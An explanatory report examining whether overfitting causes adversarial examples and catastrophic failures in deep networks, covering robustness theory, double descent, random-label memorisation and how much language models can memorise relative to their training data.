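# Does overfitting explain catastrophic failure in deep networks, and does scale cure it?

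## The claim and the background needed to test it

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, from examples. Networks that do such a task almost perfectly on ordinary inputs can fail badly on inputs that are only slightly different. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an accurate image classifier of the time, labeled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the pixel values were shifted by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, it labeled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person.

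The altered panda is an *adversarial example*: an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong although a person would not. Researchers have studied such inputs since 2013, but Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found no consensus on what causes them. One of the oldest explanations is that the network overfits, meaning that it matches its training examples so closely that it behaves erratically on inputs that fall between them.

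### Networks, training and loss

A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Its input is an image, given as a list of pixel values, and its output is a score for each possible answer. The network computes these scores in a series of *layers*. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple fixed function to it and passes on the result. Most of the parameters are the weights in these sums. *Width* is the number of units in each layer, and *depth* is the number of layers.

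*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that first reported adversarial examples, used several small networks. One reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned numerals. It takes in 784 pixel values, passes them through two layers of 200 units each, and ends in ten outputs, one per digit. With one weight per connection and one offset per unit, it has 199,210 parameters, about three for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

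The *training set* is the set of labeled examples the network learns from. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match those labels. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss. The *test set* is a separate set of labeled examples not used in training, so the error rate on it estimates how well the network will do on new inputs from the same source. After training, Szegedy and colleagues' digit network misclassified none of the training images and 1.54% of the test images.

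Adversarial examples come from running the same machinery on the input. The calculus that gives the effect of each parameter on the loss also gives the effect of each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues left the parameters alone and moved the pixels by a small amount ε in whichever direction raised the loss:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J the loss. The calculation takes one pass and requires no search.

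In this report, *catastrophic failures* are large, often confident errors on inputs close to, or of the same kind as, inputs that the network handles correctly. They occur in networks whose training went well by every ordinary measure. They are different from failures of training, in which the loss grows without limit (diverges) or stays high, and the network does badly on everything, which is clear from its test error.

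### Average error and worst-case error

Two error rates are in play, and much confusion comes from running them together. *Average error* is the share of randomly drawn test inputs that the network gets wrong. *Worst-case error* is the share it gets wrong when an adversary may first alter each input, within a set limit ε, in whatever way does the most harm. If f(x) is the network's answer for input x, then

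average error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

worst-case error = P[ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Worst-case error is always at least as high as error on the unmodified inputs, because the adversary can leave an input unchanged. *Robust accuracy* is one minus the worst-case error.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest alteration to each training image that would change the digit network's answer, and they found one every time. The alterations had an average size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors on the same images, and noise of size 0.3 raised the error rate only to 4.3%. The damage therefore depends far more on the direction of a disturbance than on its size, and random noise almost never points in a harmful direction.

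More than a decade of work has narrowed the gap without closing it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard network had 94.78% ordinary accuracy but 0% robust accuracy when each colour value could change by up to 8/255 of its range. One of the most robust networks reached 71.07% robust accuracy. That figure is an upper bound, because nobody can try every alteration and a stronger attack might find more errors.

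Ordinary training lowers the average loss without constraining the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the result as accurate but brittle. In *adversarial training*, the network learns from inputs altered to cause the most error. The same work describes this method as robust but conservative, and proposes a middle course that tolerates errors on a small proportion of the possible alterations.

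Two further quantities connect the error rates to the shape of the function. The *margin* of an input is its distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. The *Lipschitz constant* L is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, taken over all pairs of inputs:

L = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

In this formula, f is the network's numerical output, not the label read off from it. A small L means that f is smooth, and smoothness guarantees a margin. Suppose a network has a single output, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog", and the output for some picture is s. The answer changes only if the output moves by at least |s|, which requires the picture to move by at least |s|/L.

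A small L would rule out adversarial examples, but a large L does not show that they exist. It means only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly in a place no real input comes near. Szegedy and colleagues made this point about their own figures. They bounded the constant of each of eight layers in AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and got values between 2.75 and 11. The bound for the whole network is the product of these values, nearly 800,000, which is too large to rule out adversarial examples.

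### The overfitting argument and two conclusions about size

Suppose nineteen of twenty dots on graph paper lie close to a gently rising line, and one lies far above it because somebody wrote down the wrong value. A straight line drawn through the dots misses the bad one and predicts new dots well. A curve that passes through every dot, including the bad one, *interpolates* the data. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and Mitra write this as f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example i.

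Such a curve can swing wildly between all the dots, which makes it wrong nearly everywhere, or it can follow the ruler's line except for a narrow spike up to the bad dot and back. The spike is an *unstable region*, a set of inputs on which the output changes sharply and wrongly, even though the function handles nearby inputs correctly. If the spike has height h and width w, the Lipschitz constant is at least about 2h/w, so narrowing the spike lowers the average error but raises the Lipschitz constant.

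With this picture in hand, the overfitting argument has three premises:

1. Deep networks fit their training data too closely.
2. Fitting the training data too closely creates unstable regions.
3. Those regions cause the catastrophic failures seen in practice.

In *Adversarial Examples*, a lecture for a Berkeley course on deep networks, Levine summarizes the claim that networks have so many parameters that they tend to overfit, which makes it easy to find inputs with absurd outputs. Levine thinks this is probably false and derives three predictions from it. Separately trained networks should have quite different adversarial examples, since each would overfit in its own way. Simple models with few parameters should not have the problem. The boundary between classes should be highly curved near an adversarial example. Levine reads the evidence as contradicting all three predictions. Goodfellow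 and colleagues had already offered a rival explanation, that networks are too linear.

But rejecting the argument as a whole does not show which premise is false. If a network can interpolate its data and stay smooth, the second premise is false. If interpolation does create spikes but the observed failures have another cause, the third premise is false and the first two can still be true. "Too closely" is also ambiguous. If it means only that the network fits every training example, the digit network qualifies. If it means that the fit is close enough to harm predictions on new data, a test error of 1.54% is weak evidence of that. The argument needs one meaning of the phrase that makes all three premises true.

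The argument's implications for network size are just as unsettled. Someone who accepts the argument will probably conclude that bigger networks overfit more and fail worse, because more parameters make close fitting easier. Classical statistics supports that conclusion, but practice does not, at least for average error. *Sensitivity and Generalization* (2018) notes that larger networks often do better on new data, contrary to what classical measures of complexity would predict, and in some experiments test error rises with size and then falls again.

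The opposite conclusion has a theorem behind it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that for a broad class of data and models, fitting the data smoothly takes d times as many parameters as merely fitting it, where d is the number of input dimensions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026), which extends the result to further kinds of data, states it as a floor under the Lipschitz constant:

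Lip(f) ≳ ε √(nd/p)

The model has p parameters and fits n noisy examples, and ε now measures how far the fit goes below the noise level. Ignoring logarithmic factors, quadrupling p halves the lower bound. On the graph paper, a curve with few parameters to spare has to be jagged to hit every dot, while a more flexible one can be smoother. On this account, networks are unstable because they are too small, and *overparameterised* networks, those with more parameters than interpolation needs, could avoid the problem. The theorem rules out smoothness for small networks but doesn't establish whether training makes large ones smooth.

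### Rare errors that lie close to almost every input

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network with 98% or 99% accuracy could also misclassify some point very close to nearly every input. They suggested that adversarial examples might have extremely low probability and yet be dense, like the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two points on a line, but a point chosen at random has probability zero of being rational.

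Spikes can do the same. Suppose 1,000 training points are spread evenly along a line of length 1, every tenth one has a wrong label, and the curve fits each wrong label with a spike one millionth wide. The 100 spikes cover one ten-thousandth of the line, so the average error is tiny, but no point on the line is more than about 0.005 from a spike. With 100,000 points, every tenth one still wrong, and spikes one ten-billionth wide, the spikes cover only a millionth of the line, but every point is within about 0.00005 of one. The average error has fallen with more data, but the worst case is worse because a much smaller shift can move any point onto a spike.

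Belkin and colleagues proved a general version. They assume *label noise* everywhere, meaning that the recorded label at any input has some chance of being wrong. They also assume a classifier that interpolates and whose average error still approaches the best possible as the data grow. Then, for any distance and any probability below one, enough data will put every input within that distance of a wrong answer with at least that probability. The proof covers the input space with small balls and uses enough data that each ball is likely to contain a mislabelled example, which the classifier must reproduce. This is the best support for the second premise, that close fitting creates unstable regions. However, the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so for images with hundreds of pixels, filling them all would take more data than could ever exist. The theorem shows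 that an accurate classifier can be unstable, but not that a wrong label caused the panda to be misclassified.

High-dimensional geometry can produce the same pattern without any wrong labels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that in many dimensions, most points of any set that fills less than half the space lie very close to its edge. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a formula for how close. If a network misclassifies at least a share μ of images with random noise of size σ, then the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1% and noise of size 0.1, that distance is 0.23. Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same noise adds up to a distance of about 5.5 from the original.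 So at least half the noisy images are more than twenty times closer to an error than to the original image.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The 50 million training points were all different and correctly labelled. The network made no errors on 20 million new random points, but a directed search found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere lay 1.25 apart. It is hard to call this overfitting in the sense of the graph-paper example, since the data had no noise to fit. Limited data did matter in a companion experiment, where a simpler network suited to the task found a perfect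 solution with an unlimited supply of examples, but with a million examples again had errors too rare for random sampling to detect.

Finding a wrong answer close to nearly every input is therefore not enough to show whether the cause is a spike around a bad label or an effect of dimension. Geometry also doesn't make such errors inevitable on real data. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network's errors were much closer, at an average distance of 1.3, even though its error rate was slightly lower, at 0.7%. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) measured the geometric effect on actual datasets and also concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

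## What it means to call a network overfitted, and whether language models are

The overfitting argument starts from the premise that deep networks fit their training data too closely. Whether that is true depends on the meaning of "too closely", and people who call a model overfitted may have any of five conditions in mind:

- *Generalisation gap*: the model does much worse on test data than on its training data.
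- *Noise fitting*: the model reproduces accidents of its training data, such as wrong labels.
- *Excess size*: a smaller model trained on the same data would have a lower test error.
- *Benchmark tuning*: developers have picked or trained the model to do well on a particular test, so its score overstates how it would do on fresh examples of the same task.
- *Staleness*: the world has changed since somebody collected the data.

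In textbooks, overfitting usually means a generalisation gap. *What is overfitting?* (2021) describes this as the concept people agree on most readily, but adds that some instead compare the training error with the lowest error any model could reach. The modeller decides how large a gap counts as overfitting, so even the usual definition has no fixed threshold.

A model can have one of these conditions without the others. The nearest-neighbour method stores every training example and gives a new input the label of the closest one, so it fits all the noise in the data. Yet the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) that, with enough data and under mild assumptions, its error is at most twice the lowest possible. A network trained on ten correctly labelled photographs has no noise to fit but probably has a large gap.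 A model can also be stale without fitting its data closely. For example, a model that predicts the price of a loaf of bread from its 2010 average is wrong today, though it has only one parameter.

### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished a 2017 experiment that is still the plainest evidence that networks can fit noise. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". Several standard networks still reached zero training error with the same training settings and only a modest increase in training time. Their test error was 90%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the Inception V3 network matched 95.20% of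 the random labels.

The researchers also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fit these training sets perfectly too, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. A network can therefore learn the real pattern and memorise the exceptions at the same time.

This result is less surprising given how little information the labels contain. Recording one of ten equally likely labels takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so all 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 take about 166,000 bits. The networks each had more than a million parameters. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights, a small number for an image classifier.

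*Regularisation* is any addition to training that discourages complicated solutions. One common kind, *weight decay*, pulls all the weights towards zero. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks still fit the random labels perfectly with weight decay switched on (AlexNet did not), although many people had assumed that regularisation keeps large networks from memorising. Regularisation helps on new data, but a network can still be useful without it. With all regularisation switched off, Inception V3 trained on the true labels classified 59.80% of ImageNet test images correctly, which is about 18 points worse than with regularisation but far better than the 0.1% expected from guessing.

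The first premise is true of image classifiers trained to zero training error if "overfitted" means only that they interpolate, fitting every training example. If it means that they fit noise, the premise is also true wherever the labels contain mistakes. Neither meaning implies that the fit is close enough to do harm.

### Whether a closer fit must cost accuracy

The classical reason for expecting harm is the *bias–variance decomposition*. Suppose the true value at input x is μ(x), each measurement adds random noise with variance σ², and a trained model predicts μ̂(x). Averaged over all the training sets one might have drawn, the squared error on a new measurement is

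expected squared error = σ² + (E[μ̂(x)] − μ(x))² + Var[μ̂(x)]

The middle term is the squared bias, where bias is how far the model's average prediction is from the truth. The last term is the variance, which is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Textbooks usually add that larger models have less bias and more variance, so the best model is medium-sized.

Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, accepts the equation but rejects the added claim that one term must grow when the other shrinks. Nothing in the algebra requires this, and both terms can be zero. For example, if data points lie exactly on a sloping line, a model that always predicts their average height is biased, and its prediction also shifts with the sample. Adding one parameter, for the slope, removes both errors. Recht advises finding many models that interpolate the training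 set and keeping the one with the lowest test error.

Readers in a Tildes discussion of *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* replied that teachers present the trade-off as a rule of thumb, useful for beginners who assume that more fitting is always better. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) gave a more technical reply before Recht's post appeared. It re-examined cases in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow. It replaced the raw number of parameters with an *effective* number, which measures how flexibly a model uses its training labels when it predicts at new inputs. The test error of decision trees, boosting (which adds up many small models) and a form of linear regression followed the textbook U-shape when plotted against this effective number.

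The trade-off therefore still holds in these cases, but for the effective number of parameters, which stopped rising past a certain point even though the raw count kept growing. Both sides can agree that counting parameters does not show whether a model is overfitted, which undercuts the step from "many parameters" to "overfitted" in the argument about deep networks.

Some cost of fitting noise is unavoidable, though, and Shalizi derives how much. Suppose someone takes fresh measurements at the same n inputs the model trained on. On average, the error on these exceeds the training error by

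(2/n) Σᵢ Cov(εᵢ, μ̂(xᵢ))

Here εᵢ is the noise in the i-th training measurement, and the covariance measures how much the prediction follows that noise. A model that interpolates follows it completely, so each covariance equals σ² and the gap is 2σ². Half of that comes from the new noise and half from the old noise that the model has memorised. Every interpolating model has this gap at its training inputs. The formula does not cover the error between those inputs, where some interpolating models do far better than others.

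### Tuning to a benchmark

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for years. If they had gradually tuned their models to those images, the scores would mean little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran the published models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, and each improvement on the old set went with a somewhat larger improvement on the new set. If researchers had tuned their models to the old images, newer models should have lost most of their lead on the new ones.

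Recht concluded that it is very hard to overfit to a test set by reusing it, and that small changes in the data are the greater danger. The blogger levon003 disputes the first point with a simulation, training 24 versions of one model on 400 examples, testing each on 100, and treating the best test score as the "published" one. Over 600 repetitions, this score overstated the true accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average.

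The two results are compatible because the test sets differ in size. With 100 test examples and accuracy near 92%, chance alone moves a score by almost 3 points, so the best of 24 scores is likely to be inflated by luck. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, chance moves a score by about 0.2 points, so picking the best score inflates it much less.

The problem is subtler in language models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study developers who train a model using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks, but not the test questions themselves. They don't regard this as cheating, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models and claims that new abilities appear with scale. Such training may inflate a model's score, but an inflated score is not evidence of unstable regions around the model's inputs.

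### The claim that frontier models are massively overfit

*What if bigger models, like bigger stars, fail faster?*, an essay from the AI-assisted part of Venkatesh Rao's newsletter, makes a broader charge. It credits Emmett Shear with the observation that frontier models (the most capable ones) are barely regularised and therefore massively overfit. Rao paraphrases the remark without quoting Shear or saying where he made it. Shear founded Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025) describes his company Softmax's work on simulations with many AI agents.

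Rao also argues that models have grown much faster than the supply of good data, so the larger ones fit temporary quirks of human culture as well as its lasting patterns. As the world changes, he says, a small model gets worse slowly, while a large one "degrades quickly and fails sharply".

Shear's reported remark is about noise fitting, and the only support given for it is the lack of regularisation. That isn't enough, because Zhang and colleagues' networks still did well on new images with regularisation switched off. Rao's argument begins with noise fitting and ends with staleness, and he presents no measurements of either. He doesn't compare training loss with test loss, or large models with small ones as they age.

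Rao's premise that newer models train on datasets only marginally larger than those of their predecessors also looks doubtful. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen, 2024) reports that Qwen's training data grew in one generation from 7 trillion to 18 trillion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

Even if large models did lose accuracy faster as the world changed, the reason could be that they knew more to begin with, rather than that they were overfitted. A large model that has learned the details of a tax law will give wrong answers once parliament amends the law, but a small model that never learned those details was already giving wrong answers, so its accuracy falls less.

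*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, a study of code generation, comes closest to providing experimental support for sharper failure. In the study, language models continued Python programs that swap the names of two built-in functions. Larger models had a stronger tendency to keep using the names in the ordinary way, which was now wrong. This failure does grow with size, but it involves a strong habit overriding an unusual instruction, and that habit is hardly noise, because it is right in almost all Python code.

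### How much a language model can store

A direct way to test the charge is to compare what a language model can memorise with what it reads. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count memorisation in bits. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, because likely text gets a short code. The amount that a model has memorised about a passage x is the number of bits it saves compared with a reference model, one that knows the language in general but has no special knowledge of this dataset:

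memorised bits = log₂ max{p_model(x), p_ref(x)} − log₂ p_ref(x)

The comparison matters because a correct output doesn't prove memorisation. A model may complete "2 + 2 =" without ever having seen that line.

To measure the most a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 704 bits. As the number of strings grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

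The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with a different family of small models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Both numbers measure how much the models stored during training and are not proven upper limits on what they could store.

Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 259 billion bits, or 0.014 bits per training token. The table repeats the calculation for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and for the smallest of Meta's first Llama 3 models, which Morris and colleagues use as their example of recent practice.

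| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Bits it could store per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 250 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.002 |

To interpolate its training text, a model would have to predict every next token with near certainty. If general knowledge of language narrows the next token down to about eight equally likely choices, the model has to memorise the remaining three bits for each token. Qwen2.5-72B has room for about one two-hundredth of that at 3.6 bits per parameter. Even if it could store a full 16 bits in each 16-bit parameter, which is impossible in practice, it would fall short by a factor of almost fifty.

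This contradicts a passing remark in *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how many parameters a stable classifier needs. They write that contemporary language models "operate deep in the overparameterized interpolation regime", with enough capacity to bring training loss close to zero, but give no measurement. The claim is closest to true for GPT-3, which they cite, and is wrong by a wide margin for models trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter. Their theorem about classifiers doesn't depend on it.

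Evidence from real text supports the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages with all duplicates removed, then measured how often a model could complete a training passage word for word. As the training set grew, that rate fell until it nearly equalled the rate for passages the model had never seen. The training passages that models still completed were ones that anyone who knew the language well might have completed.

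They also tried to tell from a model's loss on a passage whether the passage had been in its training set. They measured success by the F1 score, on which 0.5 here means guessing and 1 means no mistakes. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score was 0.96 after training on 19 million passages but 0.55 after 171 million. The formula they fitted to such results predicts that the test does no better than guessing above roughly 100 training tokens per parameter. If the loss on a typical training passage is no lower than on a new one, there is essentially no generalisation gap. Nobody has run this controlled test on a model the size of Qwen2.5-72B, but the score clearly falls as the amount of training data grows.

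Some writers think language models have the opposite problem. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes that human brains generalise well because they are enormously overparameterised for the small amount of data they receive, and that AI developers should train much larger networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. Goedecke, summarising the proposal, notes that frontier labs do the exact opposite. Gwern's remedy is speculative, but its starting point, that current models have few parameters for the amount of data they are trained on, fits the arithmetic above much better than Shear's reported remark does.

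### Where language models can still overfit

An average of 0.014 bits per token is too little for a model to memorise all its training data, but it could still memorise part of it. If Qwen2.5-72B used its whole capacity on a small subset of texts, at three bits per token, it could store about 86 billion tokens word for word. That is half a percent of its training data, or the length of several hundred thousand books. Which texts a model memorises depends largely on which ones are repeated in its training data.

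Developers who run short of new text sometimes deliberately train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the data are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that further passes add less and less, and eventually nothing.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) considers the extreme case of a fixed dataset and unlimited computing power. Under standard settings, adding passes over the data or parameters eventually makes the model overfit. The paper then tunes the regularisation and finds that the best weight decay is 30 times the usual value. With that setting, test loss again fell steadily as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the achievable loss further.

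These results partly support the first half of Shear's remark. Standard regularisation is far too light for a model that reads the same text many times, though this does little harm while most of the text is new. If computing power keeps growing faster than the supply of text, labs that keep their present settings could end up with models that are overfitted both in having a generalisation gap and in being too large. The same experiments suggest that labs could avoid much of this problem by increasing weight decay.

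Accidental repetition is harder to control, because the same licences, news stories and famous quotations appear on many web pages. Even in a single pass through its dataset, a model may be trained on such a passage thousands of times. Carlini and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), found that models reproduce more of their training text word for word the more often it occurs in the data, and that larger models reproduce more than smaller ones. Morris and colleagues cut an already deduplicated dataset into 64-token pieces, found that 1–2% of the pieces were still duplicates, and removed those too before measuring anything.

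*Fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a small specialised dataset, reverses the proportions. Suppose a developer fine-tunes all the parameters of a 72-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The model then has 14,400 parameters for every token and can easily memorise the whole dataset.

Overfitting does not always make a language model worse. Language models that always choose the most likely next token tend to produce dull, repetitive text. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on very small datasets until their training loss was close to zero. The resulting models were badly overfitted by the usual definition, but they wrote better open-ended text, with less repetition.

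## Why fitting every training example can leave average accuracy intact

Image classifiers can memorise thousands of wrong labels and still classify new photographs well. Other models that fit such errors predict badly, and the difference depends largely on how many ways a model can fit the same data.

### Test error below, at and above the interpolation threshold

The *interpolation threshold* is the size at which a model can only just fit every training example. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured test error on both sides of this threshold and named the resulting curve *double descent*. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak at the threshold, and then falls again, typically below its earlier minimum.

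A small example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere, but the measurements are 0.1 at x = 1 and −0.1 at x = 1.1. A constant model has one parameter and predicts the average, 0, which is correct. A straight line has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, and only one line passes through both points. Its slope is −2, so at x = 3 it predicts −3.9. Because no other line fits both points, small measurement errors lead to large prediction errors elsewhere.

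Above the threshold, infinitely many parameter settings fit the data, so the result depends on which one the training method picks. The usual choice in theory is the *minimum-norm* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights:

θ̂ = the θ with the smallest ‖θ‖² for which Xθ = y

Here each row of X is a training input and y lists the labels. Gradient descent on a linear model reaches this solution when all weights start at zero, even without an explicit constraint that selects it.

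The minimum-norm solution spreads a label's error across all the weights. Suppose a single training example has p input values, each +1 or −1, and a label that is too high by e. If p is 1, the whole error goes into the only weight, and every new prediction is off by e. If p is 100, the error changes each weight by only e/100. The model still reproduces the wrong label exactly, but on a new input with random signs the hundred small errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of e/10.

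For n examples with p independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, label noise of variance σ² adds the following to the average squared error:

σ² · p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1

σ² · n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1

With 100 examples, these formulas trace out the peak:

| Parameters | Error added by noise, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
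| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

But the table doesn't show what happens to the real pattern. If all inputs have equal variance, the minimum-norm solution spreads the pattern as thinly as the noise. In the lecture slides *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*, Bartlett (2022) calls the result a "low variance estimate of 0", meaning that noise barely affects the model's predictions because they are all close to zero. Extra parameters help only when something makes the solution favour the real pattern.

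Belkin and colleagues argue that larger models can predict better because a larger set of functions contains smoother candidates that pass through the same points. They trained a model on 10,000 MNIST digits by computing N fixed random functions of each image and learning only how to weight them. At N = 10,000, the threshold for fitting every example, the model had no predictive ability. With more functions, its error fell below the minimum it had reached before the threshold, and the limiting case of infinitely many functions did best. The size of the weights also peaked at the threshold. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, going from 40 functions to 4,000 cut the norm of the weights from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve looked much smoother. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) shows the same effect with a polynomial of degree 1,000, trained by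 gradient descent, that passes through every noisy point and still follows the true curve closely.

Two-layer networks gave a similar curve, which peaked where the number of parameters equalled the number of examples times the number of classes. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. This can't be a general rule, because it implies that a network would need about a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, and Inception V3 matched 95% of random labels on ImageNet with a small fraction of that number.

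### Label noise, training time and the regime where more data hurts

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the curve in modern networks by varying the width of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and training each version for up to 4,000 *epochs*, or passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error only levelled off around the threshold. When they made some labels wrong, test error peaked there instead, and more wrong labels made the peak higher. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a peak appeared even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that any pattern a model cannot represent acts like noise, because the model has to fit those points as well.

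They also replaced the parameter count with the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure T, the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples ≤ ε }

They set ε to 0.1. Widening the network or training it for longer raises this number, and they hypothesize that test error may rise only when this number is close to the number of training examples. The hypothesis correctly predicts that changes which make the data harder to fit, such as randomly cropping and flipping the images, move the peak in test error towards larger models. But it doesn't specify how wide the dangerous range is, so a developer can't use it to determine in advance whether a particular network is inside that range.

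More data also makes a training set harder to fit, which can make some models worse. The researchers trained translation models on 4,000 and then on 18,000 German–English sentence pairs. The extra data helped most models, but it also moved the peak to larger sizes, and some medium-sized models near the new peak did worse despite having 4.5 times as much data. OpenAI, where one of the researchers worked, noted that the experiment had no added label noise.

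*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in linear regression. With 200 parameters, by the formulas above, the error from noise is 1.0σ² for 100 examples, 21σ² for 190 and 0.11σ² for 2,000. Someone with 190 examples does not need to discard half of them, because the best amount of regularisation removes the double-descent shape in such models, according to a proof cited in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019).

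Regularisation and early stopping are also likely reasons why practitioners seldom see the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the peak is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. Another reason, from the arithmetic on memorisation, is that models trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter never come near the threshold.

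Double descent can also occur during training. A large network's test error may fall, rise as the network begins to fit the wrong labels, and then fall again if training continues. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input followed the same pattern. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) tested noise levels from 0 to 10% and inferred that the second descent does not occur below a critical level.

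Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks with seven, five and three layers on CIFAR-10, with 30% of the training images mislabelled. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. By epoch 7,000 it had also learned most of the wrong labels, and its test loss had risen. Its test loss then fell until training stopped at epoch 100,000. The two smaller networks eventually fit the wrong labels equally well, after ten times as many epochs, but their test loss never fell a second time. Fitting the noise completely is therefore not enough to cause the second descent.

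Kubo and colleagues propose that the largest network handles the exceptions on a separate path. In its later layers, correctly and wrongly labelled pictures of frogs produced increasingly different activity. But the five-layer network separated them about as well and had no second descent, so separation cannot be the whole explanation.

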